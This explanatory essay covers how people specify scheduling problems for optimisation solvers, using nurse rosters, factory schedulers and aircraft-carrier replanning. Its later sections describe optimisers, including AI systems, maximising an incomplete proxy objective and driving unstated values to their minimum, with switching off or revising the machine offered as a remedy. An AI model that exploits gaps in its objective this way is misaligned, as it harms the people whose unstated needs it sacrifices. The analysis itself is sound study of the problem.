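# Human judgement in automated optimisation: unstated constraints and values in scheduling

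## What a scheduling solver does and what people must tell it

In mathematics, optimisation means choosing the best option from a large set of alternatives while staying within certain limits. Scheduling is one of its older uses. Researchers have worked on computer-assisted staff scheduling since the 1950s, and two papers from 1976 gave the problem of assigning nurses to shifts its present form. Hospitals, schools and delivery firms can now leave much of the search for a schedule to a *solver*, a program that looks for a feasible or best solution to a mathematically stated problem. People still have to specify who can work when, which rules apply, and what would make one schedule better than another, and a good deal of what they know about a decent schedule never reaches the program.

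### A roster for seven nights

Suppose a ward needs one nurse on duty each night from Monday to Sunday. Four nurses could do the work. Ana costs 100 a night, Ben 110, Cara 115 and Dev 120, and the ward manager wants the week to cost as little as possible.

A solver cannot start from that paragraph. Someone has to turn it into a *formulation*, the mathematical statement that consists of decision variables, constraints and an objective. The decision variables are the quantities that the solver may set. Here there is one for each pair of a nurse and a night, written xₙₜ, where n stands for the nurse and t for the night (1 for Monday, 7 for Sunday). The variable is 1 if nurse n works on night t and 0 if not, so four nurses and seven nights make 28 variables. The whole formulation takes three lines:

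```
minimise      Σₙ Σₜ cₙ xₙₜ
subject to    Σₙ xₙₜ = 1        for each night t = 1, …, 7
              xₙₜ ∈ {0, 1}      for each nurse n and each night t
```

The symbol cₙ is what nurse n costs per night, which is 100 for Ana and 120 for Dev. The sign Σ means "add up", with Σₙ adding over the four nurses and Σₜ over the seven nights. The product cₙxₙₜ equals the nurse's nightly cost if nurse n works on night t and zero otherwise, so the double sum in the top line is the week's wage bill. That sum is the *objective*, the quantity the solver minimises (in other problems, maximises). The middle line requires each night's four variables to add up to 1, and the last line allows each variable to be only 0 or 1, so exactly one nurse works each night.

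With four choices on each of seven nights, 4⁷, or 16,384, rosters obey these rules. A computer could list them all, but a month of thirty nights has more than a billion billion rosters, which is too many to list.

Google's *Employee Scheduling*, a tutorial for the company's CP-SAT solver, has a slightly richer example, with four nurses and three shifts a day for three days. Each nurse works at most one shift a day and at least two overall. The problem takes 36 variables, and 5,184 schedules satisfy the rules. CP-SAT is currently used to schedule nurses, as in *Application of Constraint Programming with Satisfiability in Nurse Scheduling* (2026). Scheduling problems for real wards have the same parts but are much bigger. *Building Better Nurse Scheduling Algorithms* (2008) gives typical dimensions of 30 nurses and 411 possible shift patterns. With a variable for every pairing of nurse and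 pattern, such a problem has about 12,000 variables and 100 constraints.

### Hard rules, soft rules and "best"

The one-nurse-per-night rule is a *hard constraint*, which every acceptable solution must satisfy. The solver may break a *soft constraint*, but doing so adds a stated penalty to the objective. *Roster Evaluation Based on Classifiers for the Nurse Rostering Problem* (2018) points out that hard constraints add nothing to the objective's value.

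A roster that satisfies every hard constraint is *feasible*, and one that breaks any of them is *infeasible*. People also call a whole problem infeasible when no solution can satisfy all its hard constraints. If all four nurses ask for the same Saturday off, and the modeller (whoever writes the formulation) enters each request as a hard constraint, the ward's problem becomes infeasible. The solver will report that no roster exists, and somebody has to decide which request to refuse. A feasible solution is *optimal* if no other feasible solution has a better objective value. Several rosters may be optimal.

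Published formulations show which rules tend to be hard constraints and which tend to carry penalties. In *A Constraint-directed Local Search Approach to Nurse Rostering Problems* (2009), the hard constraints include a limit of six working days in a row. A night shift on its own carries a penalty of 100, and a single day off between working days carries a penalty of 10. Somebody had to choose these penalties, which are weights that set how much one goal counts against another.

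People also decide which constraints are hard and which are soft. Most nurses dislike working a morning shift the day after an afternoon shift, and *A Flexible Mixed Integer Programming framework for Nurse Scheduling* (2012) models this preference both as a hard constraint, which rules out every roster with that sequence, and as a penalty, which allows the sequence when avoiding it would worsen the overall score. The choice does not always follow the legal standing of the rule. *Nurse rostering (INRC 2010)*, an example problem in the documentation of another solver, OptaPlanner, treats contract obligations such as the maximum number of consecutive working days as soft, on the grounds that the business frequently violates them.

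Some products add a level between hard and soft constraints. *PlanningAI Concepts*, documentation from the solver maker Timefold, describes "medium" constraints that push the solver to fill as many shifts as it can when there are too few people to fill them all. Hard constraints take strict priority over soft ones, so a plan that breaks no hard constraints but has a soft score of minus 1,000,000 still beats a plan with a perfect soft score that breaks one hard constraint. A modeller who labels a mild preference "hard" therefore gives it priority over every soft goal in the model, possibly without noticing.

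### Proving that nothing cheaper exists

A solver can prove that no roster is cheaper than the one it has found, without checking every roster. The most common method for problems like this is branch and bound, which Gamrath, in *Heuristic and Exact Search in Mixed-Integer Programming*, traces to Land and Doig (1960) and Dakin (1965). The solver first drops the requirement that the variables be whole numbers, so that half a nurse may work a night. This relaxed problem is far easier to solve, and because it still allows every roster the original allowed, its lowest cost is a lower bound on the true lowest cost. If the relaxed answer contains a fraction, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one where that nurse works that night and one where she does not, and repeats the procedure in each. When a relaxed answer comes out in whole numbers, it is a real roster, and the cheapest real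 roster so far sets an upper bound. If a hospital's solver has found a roster that costs 9,400, and the relaxed cost of some branch is 9,500, every roster in that branch costs at least 9,500. The solver can then discard the whole branch, which may contain millions of rosters. The gap is the difference between the upper bound and the smallest lower bound among the branches still open. The solver can stop when the gap is zero, which demonstrates optimality, according to *Mixed-Integer Programming (MIP)*, a primer from the commercial solver maker Gurobi.

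This can take a long time, because in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Concepts* describes a "proof phase" in which the solver has found the optimal solution but not yet proved that it is optimal. Many users don't wait for the proof. For *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people who build optimisation models for a living. They found that these modellers usually agreed a time limit with the client, in one case fifteen minutes for a monthly planning run, and accepted a solution that was good enough by then.

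When the solver does prove that a schedule is optimal, the proof applies only to the problem as written. For the ward, it would show that no way of setting the 28 variables to 0 or 1, with one nurse per night, gives a smaller wage bill. It would not show whether the nurses could stand the week, because the formulation doesn't include sleep or Dev's exam on Thursday.

In *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, a textbook on applying such methods to organisations, Ackoff and Sasieni (1968) wrote that optimisation yields the best solution to the problem as the model describes it, and that no model describes a real problem exactly. They reasoned that if the model is a good representation, its optimum is a good approximation to the real one and much better than the practice it replaces. That seems too optimistic, since a model can be almost entirely accurate and still omit a crucial rule. Ackoff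 later became much more critical. In *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979), he argued that the field's concept of optimisation and its pursuit of objectivity were deficient, and that only a comprehensive rethinking of the field could mend them.

### Facts, requirements and value choices

The people who describe a scheduling problem are doing three different jobs, often in the same meeting and sometimes in the same sentence.

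People must give the solver facts, such as that Ana costs 100 a night, Ben has the qualification for this ward, and Cara is on leave until Tuesday. These statements are true or false, and someone can check them against a payroll file or a certificate. If Ben's certificate expired last month, any roster that includes him is wrong, whatever anyone prefers.

People also state requirements, which are rules imposed by a law, a contract or a ward policy. AMPL's *Workforce shift scheduling*, an example from the maker of a modelling language, limits each worker to 40 hours a week and requires 12 hours of rest between shifts. The four-nurse formulation has no such rule. If a manager takes rest between shifts for granted, neither the manager nor the modeller may think to raise it.

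Scheduling also involves value choices, such as who works the weekend. In any roster where Ana works Tuesday night and Ben works Saturday night, swapping their shifts leaves the total cost the same, because the formulation assigns the same cost to both nights. But Ben now has Saturday night off and Ana doesn't. Neither payroll files nor labour law can settle which roster is better. That depends on how much each of them minds, who worked last Saturday, and whether the manager thinks either of those things should count.

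A problem is *value-laden* when its best answer depends on whose interests count, and how much. Cutting pipes from stock lengths with the least waste is hardly value-laden, since nearly everyone involved wants less scrap. Rostering is nearly always value-laden. Even minimising the wage bill is a value choice, because it counts the hospital's money and leaves out what the nurses care about. The AMPL example has ten employees available and aims to use as few as possible, so that the rest are free to work at the company's other stores. A worker who wanted those hours, or who didn't want to travel to another store, might have chosen a different objective.

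In practice these categories blur. Timefold sorts constraints in much the same way, into laws of the universe (nobody can work in two places at once), legislation and employee preferences. Yet its list of hard constraints includes both the 24 hours in a day and the terms of employment contracts. Once both are in the formulation they have the same standing, and a reader cannot tell which constraints are physical facts and which are a manager's decisions. In the OptaPlanner case, by contrast, the contract limits the number of working days in a row, but the business made that limit a soft constraint, with a penalty for breaking it. In effect, the business chose to let its own needs sometimes outweigh the nurse's contract, which may well be sensible for a ward that is short of staff.

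### Describing, solving, inspecting, revising

People rarely specify all of this at the first attempt. Lawless and colleagues interviewed 15 model builders, who described six stages, from eliciting the problem to deployment, with constant backtracking between them. Clients' first descriptions were vague and sometimes contradictory. One transport analyst with more than a decade of experience said, "99% of the time, something was not included in the model." The client looks at the result and objects that something in it is impossible, and the analyst has to answer that nobody mentioned it. Another interviewee would first run a model with no constraints, then add them one at a time, checking whether the solution behaved as expected. The 99% is one person's impression, and the sample was small. All the interviewees worked in the United States, and the researchers found six of them through personal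 connections. But they came from fields as varied as defence, farming and education, and gave similar accounts of the backtracking.

On the ward, the manager might describe the week to a modeller, who writes the formulation. The solver then returns a roster. The manager reads it and remembers that Cara teaches on Friday mornings and cannot work Thursday nights. The modeller adds this constraint, the solver runs again, and the manager checks the new roster.

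Researchers call this kind of arrangement *human-AI teaming*. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) give the term's broad meaning as one or more people and one or more AI systems working interdependently towards a shared goal. They find that the field applies the term loosely. They sorted 53 experimental papers by the type of team studied and found five distinct clusters, which makes them doubt that findings carry over from one paper to another. In one study, a person and a face-recognition system decided whom to let into a building, while in another, two people and an AI flew a photographic reconnaissance mission. Some definitions also require trust, shared mental models and a mutual sharing of intents, and a solver has no intents to share. But scheduling does have two features that Hughes and Habli use to distinguish teaming from tool use: each side's output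 depends on the other's, and the work runs over more than one interaction. For scheduling, it is therefore safest to use "human-AI teaming" as a name for the working cycle of describing, solving, inspecting and revising, without implying that the solver is a colleague.

The term "AI" needs the same caution, because in this field it covers both classical solvers and the language models that now operate them. Timefold markets its solver as "Planning AI", but the solver may well not count as AI under European law. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain which software the EU's AI Act applies to. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (February 2025), systems for improving mathematical optimisation fall outside the definition.

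Language models are used at a different point in the cycle. Lawless and colleagues describe a wave of "optimization copilots", in which a language model turns a description in ordinary language into a formulation and passes it to a conventional solver, which does the search. Any proof of optimality applies only to the formulation the language model wrote. One of the interviewees, a consultant with a doctorate and long experience, was frightened that a person with no training in optimisation could get a wrong answer and not know it.

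## What planners know that the model leaves out

An *unstated constraint* is a requirement that people have but the formulation does not contain. The rule that Cara cannot work Thursday nights was one until the ward manager saw a roster that broke it. The *planner*, the person responsible for the schedule, usually has many such constraints, and so do the people who work the schedule. Their reasons for not mentioning them vary and are mostly innocent.

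### Why people leave requirements out

Some requirements seem too obvious to mention. A manager who asks for three nurses on every shift doesn't add that at least one should have worked on the ward before, because nobody who draws up rosters by hand would leave three newcomers in charge overnight. Another nurse would assume this without noticing, but the solver is given only the number of nurses required.

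Other knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that people use it in their work without having put it into words. Suppose an experienced charge nurse avoids rostering certain colleagues together on busy nights. She may say that it depends if a modeller asks for her rule, but she can pick the better of two rosters in seconds. Asking her to list her constraints will reveal very little of this knowledge.

Sometimes the only people who know about a constraint are people who weren't consulted when the model was built. For example, two hospital porters who share a car from a village with no night bus may have swapped shifts for years so that they can travel together, without their manager ever needing to know. If a solver gives one of them Tuesday night and the other Wednesday night, one of them will have no way to get home.

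A requirement can also be awkward to write down, for social or technical reasons. A manager who keeps two surgeons apart because they quarrelled last year may not want to record that in a file both of them can open. The technical difficulty appears in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, 2015), a doctoral thesis proposal at MIT, which formulates the work of the "resource nurse" who runs a hospital's labour and delivery floor as an optimisation problem. This nurse has to judge, among other things, whether a colleague can take on one more patient. The formulation represents that judgement as a capacity for each nurse and the share of it that each stage of each patient's care uses. Someone has to supply all those figures, but the resource nurse has probably never thought in numbers.

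People discover some requirements only when a schedule breaks them. A roster might put Cara on duty on Monday, Wednesday and Friday nights, so she keeps switching between sleeping by day and sleeping by night. Her manager may never have thought to forbid this, because she had never seen anyone propose it. Planners can recognise a fault in a schedule much more easily than they can list every possible fault in advance.

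Finally, a complete formulation can become outdated when conditions change. For example, a hospital may move its night pharmacy to another building, so that the ward needs two nurses after midnight, one to stay while the other fetches drugs. The staff adapt within a day or two, but the formulation still requires only one nurse.

Researchers would probably learn about the newcomers and the pharmacy from a longer questionnaire, and might learn about the shared car if they sent the questionnaire to the porters. They would learn little from the charge nurse this way, because she cannot answer the question. Researchers have had to watch people like her work to learn what they know.

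### What a factory scheduler watched for

In the 1980s, Kenneth McKay of the University of Waterloo in Canada began studying how people schedule job shops, factories where each order visits the machines in its own sequence and a scheduler decides which order goes next on which machine. Theorists had mostly treated this as a sequencing puzzle. Conway, Maxwell and Miller, who wrote an early standard work on it, admitted that their version of the problem did not exactly match any real one, and offered their results as information to weigh alongside judgement. Fox, Allen and colleagues (1983), in *ISIS*, a summary of a scheduling system from Carnegie Mellon University, instead saw the main difficulty as determining and satisfying a large number and variety of constraints.

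McKay studied scheduling constraints in practice. *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory*, a preliminary field study he published with Safayeni and Buzacott in 1988, concluded that the theory applies only where the situation is basically static and behaves like the models. A later field project, *‘Common sense’ realities of planning and scheduling in printed circuit board production* (1995), compared formal with informal scheduling practice in an industry that is far from static. Circuit board makers often change their machines, processes and production line layouts, so a description of the factory quickly goes out of date.

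*Aversion Dynamics* (McKay and Black, 2006) reviews the whole series of studies. In short case studies, McKay had noticed that schedulers spent much of their time anticipating trouble, and two long studies then focused on that behaviour. The researchers classified a decision as mechanical if the scheduler blindly applied a rule to standard data: due date, earliest release date, processing time, setup time and what each machine can do. A non-mechanical decision drew on something about the particular work or the situation around it.

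The scheduler described most fully is a man called Ralph, whom McKay studied for six months. Suppose a factory has not made a certain part for half a year, and a large order for it is due on the last day of the month. The job takes two days. Conventional scheduling software counts back from the due date and releases the job two days before the end of the month. Ralph would not do that. He might start early enough to replace the material and begin again if the first attempt failed. Or he might run a small batch first, to check that everything still worked, and make the rest at the end of the month. He thought many things could have changed since the factory last made the part, and that this risk was worth paying to reduce.

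The usual data give a solver no basis for choosing the same plan. The records hold a quantity, a processing time and a due date, and on those figures an early start only ties up material and machine time. The formulation would also need to include the date the factory last made the part and an estimate of how a long gap affects the chance of failure.

Standard models allow for uncertainty by treating breakdowns and delays as random and independent of everything else, and by adding spare time or extra stock to protect the schedule. The amount added does not depend on who is running the machine or what it processed an hour ago. McKay and Black accept this approach for a lightning strike, but they argue that schedulers can reasonably predict the triggers or consequences of many other problems that the models treat as random.

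About 10% of Ralph's daily decisions concerned future risks and what to do about them. McKay and Black report that the rest of the plan depended on these decisions. Ralph scheduled the risky jobs first and fitted the routine ones around them, so a program that made only the other 90% of decisions correctly could still produce the wrong schedule.

The figure needs some care because it describes one man and depends on a distinction between mechanical and non-mechanical decisions that the researchers drew themselves. They describe a mechanical decision as one that a computer could be considered capable of making, so the distinction shifts as software improves. Crawford, MacCarthy and Wilson (1999), in *Investigating the Work of Industrial Schedulers through Field Study*, found a more general weakness in earlier studies of scheduling practice, which lacked clearly reported and justified methods.

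Not all schedulers are like Ralph. McKay and Black met others who assumed that everything was random and simply reacted to trouble when it came. Some were new and knew no better. Some had managers who ordered them to follow fixed rules. Others had given up crafting plans because colleagues had disregarded them for so long. All three groups produced the same sequence that a standard algorithm would have produced from the same data. McKay found the results costly and chaotic where the situation had called for more than that. The second group is the most interesting for anyone installing a solver, because their managers had told them to ignore what they knew.

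Planners sometimes know that a constraint can be relaxed. Portougal and Robb, in *Production Scheduling Theory* (2000), drew on long consulting experience in Australasia and observed that a factory's capacity is seldom fixed, since managers often negotiate for enough of it to make scheduling fairly easy. McKay and Black mention schedulers who arrange overtime or borrow an operator from another production line. If a modeller makes "two operators" a hard constraint, the solver may need a lot of computation for a problem that the planner would have solved by phoning to ask for another operator.

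### Nine rules of thumb on a carrier deck

Watching Ralph shows that a planner can know things that are missing from the system, but not whether such knowledge leads to better schedules. Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, tested this for scheduling on US aircraft carriers. When a catapult breaks down or an aircraft comes back leaking fuel, supervisors have to make a new schedule at once. At the time of the study they did so without a computer. The Navy gave them no formal training in replanning and had never written down or evaluated the rules they used.

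Because this knowledge was tacit, the researchers asked more than two dozen experienced naval personnel, including former aviators and instructors of deck crew, what they would do in various situations, rather than asking them for a list. The answers were fairly consistent, although nobody had taught these people a common method. The researchers distilled the answers into nine heuristics, or rules of thumb. They then applied the rules to a problem while the interviewees watched, and invited corrections.

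Six of the rules apply generally or to work on deck:

- Change the existing schedule as little as possible.
- Save time, but never at the expense of safety.
- Stop everything if a person is in immediate danger.
- Spread the work evenly, to spare both crew and equipment.
- Keep as many catapults and other resources available as possible.
- Move traffic through the interior of the deck.

The other three cover landing order, where to park afterwards and how to treat an aircraft that develops a fault in flight.

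The researchers compared these rules with an integer linear program, a formulation of the same family as the ward's. Each variable was 1 if a given aircraft started a given task at a given moment, and 0 otherwise. In simplified notation, the objective was:

```
minimise   Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ Cᵢⱼ
```

Here Cᵢⱼ is the time at which aircraft i finishes task j, and pᵢ is the aircraft's priority on a scale from 1 to 5. Every aircraft began with a priority of 3. An aircraft with a fuel or hydraulic leak moved up to 5 and also had a deadline to start landing. Hard constraints kept two aircraft from using the same catapult at once and ruled out dangerous combinations, such as landing an aircraft while another launched from catapult 3 or 4.

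The experiment simulated a Nimitz-class carrier in three scenarios, with thirty runs of each scenario under each method. One operator did all the replanning, using either the veterans' nine rules or the solver. No team of veterans took part in the runs, so the experiment compared only their rules with the solver.

In the simplest scenario, twenty aircraft were waiting to launch when one of the three usable catapults failed. The solver and the naval personnel's rules both divided the aircraft evenly between the remaining two, and the total time was statistically the same. But the crew and the aircraft were active for longer under the solver's plans. The researchers think this is because the formulation used average arrival times for crew members and ignored their actual positions. The naval personnel's rules took account of how crews move. The extra work was only about a minute per person,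 and the crew's positions were left out deliberately because including them would have made the problem too large to solve in the time available.

The second scenario had twenty aircraft coming in to land, one with a fuel leak and one with a hydraulic fault. The rules of thumb moved the leaking aircraft forward eleven places in the landing order, while the solver moved it forward only one. That was enough to land it before its fuel ran too low, which was all the formulation required. The naval personnel also wanted the aircraft with the hydraulic fault to land late, because it might crash or block the landing strip and keep everyone else in the air for half an hour or longer. The formulation did not include the chance of a crash, but the solver still moved this aircraft back six places, compared with seven under the rules. The solver's plans also finished slightly sooner, in 54.4 minutes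 compared with 55.5.

The third scenario was the hardest. Eighteen aircraft were returning with little fuel, a supervisor wanted two more launched immediately, and one of the returning aircraft sprang a leak. The rules of thumb put the leaking aircraft at the front of the queue and moved those ahead of it back by one place each. The solver changed the place of almost every aircraft but moved the leaking one forward by only one. Each change caused a small delay that spread to other aircraft, and the delays cancelled the benefit of the new order. The solver's plans took 47.2 minutes on average, and plans made with the rules of thumb took 45.9.

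Nobody in the project had identified the delay from switching places. The people who built the simulation had not put it there on purpose, so they could not have included it in the formulation. The naval personnel had never calculated it, but their habit of changing the schedule as little as possible protected them from it.

Across the three scenarios, the rules of thumb did better on 11 of 17 measures, the solver did better on three, and they tied on the other three. Ryan and colleagues stress that most of the differences were small. On total mission time, their main measure, each method won once and they tied once. A little of the solver's deficit may be due to the researchers stopping its search after half a second. In the first and third scenarios, this left its answers up to about 2% short of the true optimum, which is not negligible when the schedules differ by one minute in 46. The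 researchers had no published data on deck operations to formally validate the simulation, although naval staff reviewed it and judged it accurate. The researchers also had to devise the measures themselves because the Navy had none.

The solver's plans were less cautious than the experts', yet safety was not significantly worse. Ryan and colleagues suggest that there may be more room for manoeuvre on deck than the experts assume. They may be right, since people do keep guarding against dangers that have passed, and an experienced person's unstated rule can be wrong. But the experts' caution was aimed at rare disasters, and thirty runs of a scenario provide little evidence of how often those occur or how much it is worth giving up to avoid them.

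Gombolay cites the study as showing that the heuristics of naval personnel outperform a solver, and explains that the program lacked full knowledge of the constraints and uncertainties the personnel had learned over months or years. This explanation fits the crew positions and the drawbacks of switching places. The claim of superiority is stronger than the original results support, since mission times were close and the solver was ahead in one scenario. Gombolay's larger aim is to have programs learn such rules from experts' choices, because writing them down by hand is laborious.

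### From research papers to hospital wards

If a solver's roster ignores what ward staff know, the manager can go back to making rosters by hand, and the two methods may never be compared. In *Nurse Scheduling*, Kellogg and Walczak (2007) found that only 30% of the systems in the research literature had been put into practice. They drew on the articles themselves, e-mail and telephone surveys, an industry database and a software catalogue. They also found that academics had very little involvement in the systems that commercial vendors offered.

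Missing constraints do not necessarily account for the other 70%. A research project can also end because it runs out of money, or because its purpose was to test an algorithm and it did so. The figure also doesn't measure how many hospitals use solvers, since a hospital can buy one from a vendor who has never read the articles. It does show that most of these formulations were never tested by giving nurses on a ward next month's roster, which would have exposed their gaps.

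Ten years later, Petrovic's *You have to get wet to learn how to swim* (2017) described much the same gap in personnel scheduling generally. The only study she knew of on whether such methods had reached practice was Kellogg and Walczak's, which covered 50 models and methods published between 1985 and 2005. Researchers had meanwhile added legal and organisational requirements, part-time staff, flexible hours and staff preferences to their formulations, and had developed many ways of solving the resulting problems, but Petrovic did not think this meant the work had a large impact on practice. A modeller can find most of those additions in a contract or collect them with a form, but the porters' shared car and Ralph's distrust of a part he hasn't made since spring are much harder to get that way.

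## Why a missing rule leads to an extreme schedule

Almost any formulation will therefore lack some of the rules that people care about. Even a small omission can do harm out of proportion to its importance, because a solver uses the freedom that the omission leaves, often all of it. The four-nurse ward is a small enough example to work through by hand.

### Seven nights for Ana

The ward's formulation requires one nurse a night and minimises the wage bill. No rule connects one night with another, so the solver can choose the nurse for each night separately. Ana costs 100 on Monday and everyone else costs more, so Ana works Monday. She is also the cheapest on the other six nights, so she works all seven for a total of 700, which is less than any other roster would cost.

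The manager would send this back and set a limit of, say, five nights per nurse. Ana then works five nights and Ben, the next cheapest, works two, for a total of 720. Tighter limits bring in Cara and then Dev:

| Most nights per nurse | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 720 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 745 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 770 |

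Ana works the maximum number of nights under every limit. The manager may have meant five nights only for emergencies, but the formulation doesn't distinguish emergencies from ordinary weeks, so Ana would work five nights every week.

Adding a rule can push the roster to another extreme that no rule prevents. Suppose the manager bans consecutive nights instead of limiting the total. The cheapest roster then costs 730, with Ana working Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday, and Ben working the other three nights. Nobody works two nights running, but Ana's sleep is disrupted all week because the formulation still has no rule against working every other night.

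A small change in the data can also change the roster completely. In the original problem, Ana still works all seven nights if her rate rises from 100 to 109, but Ben works all seven if it rises to 111, even though neither of them needs more or less sleep than before.

Honouring some of the omitted values would not have raised the weekly cost. Banning consecutive nights adds 30 to that cost when there is no limit on each nurse's total nights, 10 when the limit is five, and nothing when it is three or two. Under a limit of two, the nurses can work in the order Ana, Ben, Cara, Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev, which still costs 770. This roster also keeps Cara off Thursday nights and leaves Dev free around his Thursday exam. But 630 rosters cost 770 under that limit, and 384 of them put somebody on two nights running. If the formulation lacks the ban, nothing directs the solver to one of the other 246.

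### Why linear problems have optimal solutions at corners

To see why the solver goes all the way to a limit, drop Cara and Dev and allow fractions of a night. If Ana works *a* nights, Ben works the other 7 − *a*, and the week costs:

```
100a + 110(7 − a) = 770 − 10a
```

Each night moved from Ben to Ana saves 10, however many have already moved. The cost therefore keeps falling until *a* reaches 7 or whatever limit the manager has set.

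The same holds with any number of variables, as long as the problem is linear, meaning that the objective and the constraints only add up variables multiplied by fixed numbers. Linear constraints enclose a region with flat sides and corners. If the region is bounded, every point in it is a weighted average of its corners. Because the objective is linear, the cost at that point is the same weighted average of the costs at the corners. Splitting the week equally between Ana and Ben, for instance, costs 735, halfway between Ana's 700 and Ben's 770. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so at least one corner costs no more than any other point in the region. Other points can tie with the best corner, as they would if Ana and Ben both cost 110.

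A similar argument applies to real rosters, which allow only whole nights. The cheapest one is a corner of the smallest flat-sided region that contains all the permitted rosters.

The argument depends on the constant rate of exchange. Ana's seventh night costs the hospital the same 100 as her first, though the seventh is probably much harder on her. Suppose the modeller adds a penalty of 5 times the square of each nurse's number of nights. Ana's first night then counts as 105, her second as 115 and her third as 125, and the best roster gives the four nurses three, two, one and one nights, with wages of 755. If Ana's rate rises to 111, one of her nights goes to Cara and nothing else changes. The squared penalty removes the jump, but only because the modeller remembered that tiredness accumulates and chose a multiplier of 5.

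### What happens to the things an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a related result for a much wider class of problems. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and has a machine that can change it. The person's utility, a number for how good a state of the world is, rises with every attribute. The attributes also compete for resources. A constraint function C represents this competition. C rises with every attribute, and a state is feasible if C is at most zero. The person can describe only J of the attributes to the machine, where J is less than L. The machine receives a "proxy" objective based on those J attributes and improves it step by step, always staying feasible, until it comes as close as possible to the highest value the proxy can reach.

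They prove in their first theorem that if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. The proof is an exchange argument. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase a stated attribute, which would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled. On the ward, money saved is the stated attribute and Ana's nights off are an omitted one. The 700 roster is this kind of state because she has no nights off left to trade. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that such an outcome may not be bad, because the theorem doesn't cover how much the person minds losing the omitted attributes.

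The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss is certain and can be as large as one likes. Utility and C must be continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, and each attribute must have a lower bound. The main condition is that, for every utility level u, the states that are feasible (ignoring the lower bounds) and worth at least u to the person form a compact set. Loosely, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either infeasible or worse than u. Under these conditions, for any u, any continuous, strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any omitted attribute, there is a threshold for that attribute's lower bound. If the bound is below the threshold, fully optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person with utility of u or less. Without compactness, there is no such general guarantee. The result doesn't depend on which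 algorithm the machine uses.

The compactness condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how much utility a person gains from an attribute per unit of resource spent on it. The condition holds if this ratio never rises as the attribute grows and tends to zero, utility and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the resources each attribute requires never become negligible. Early trades can then be worthwhile while later ones do more harm than good.

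Their example is a website that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In the simulation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best feasible state gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. Optimising the proxy instead ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also left total utility lower than at the start.

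An objective that is wrong in only one place can also do severe harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task where an agent earns a large reward M for reaching its final goal, then must wait a very long time before it can earn more. The stated reward is correct everywhere except at an intermediate stage, where it gives M/20. When M is large and the wait is long enough, the policy with the highest average stated reward stays at the intermediate stage and never reaches the goal. This is a counterexample to Ackoff and Sasieni's expectation that the optimum of a good model will be close to the real optimum.

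### Which assumptions a real roster breaks

On a ward, something the manager leaves out can improve along with something she states. Suppose the nurses' contract pays 50% more from the fourth night of the week. Ana's fourth night then costs 150, more than anyone else's first, and the cheapest roster gives Ana three nights, Ben three and Cara one, for 745. A limit of three nights per nurse would produce the same roster, but nobody entered one. The manager stated only the hospital's savings, yet Ana's rest increases with them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constraint excludes such cases, because under it more of one attribute always leaves less room for the others.

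The ward's losses also have a limit. In the model, an omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh any gain, but a roster can give Ana at most seven nights a week. Laws and contracts set tighter limits when someone enters them as hard constraints. The worst possible week would still be bad for Ana, but not "arbitrarily bad".

The exchange argument also depends on small trades, in which giving up a little of one thing yields a little more of another. Rosters change by whole nights, so sometimes no such trade is available. Under a limit of two nights, breaking up Ana's rest between shifts saves nothing, so the solver may leave her rest intact by luck. Finally, the model has one person with one utility function, while a ward has at least five people with different interests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave how to combine several people's preferences to later research.

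The theorem therefore predicts poorly how bad a given roster will be, but it does show that an omission is dangerous when the solver can improve the objective by making the omitted factor worse. A manager could look for such omissions by asking what gets worse for someone each time the cost goes down.

### Remedies: change less, or ask more often

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, for which they also assume that utility is concave, C is convex and both are smooth. The first is to make the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, as long as the proxy values the stated attributes correctly. They concede that it is hard to hold many unlisted attributes constant. A hospital could approximate this remedy by starting from a roster that staff have accepted and limiting how many shifts the solver may move. The naval personnel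 on the carrier deck followed a similar rule of thumb.

The second remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the machine off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the machine could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a stated one, and the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume a machine that wastes nothing and reduces omitted attributes only to benefit stated ones. If the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, small improvements in the proxy are real improvements, but the person must step in before the machine has moved too far.

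Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the proxy contains only the attributes that currently matter most and least per unit of resource, and the machine holds everything else constant. The process then converges to the person's true optimum. But it requires someone who always knows how much each attribute matters at the margin, including those nobody wrote down at the start. A scheduling solver also returns a finished roster, which may have nothing in common with last week's, rather than moving in small steps that a manager could watch.

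### Two searches that exploited an incomplete score

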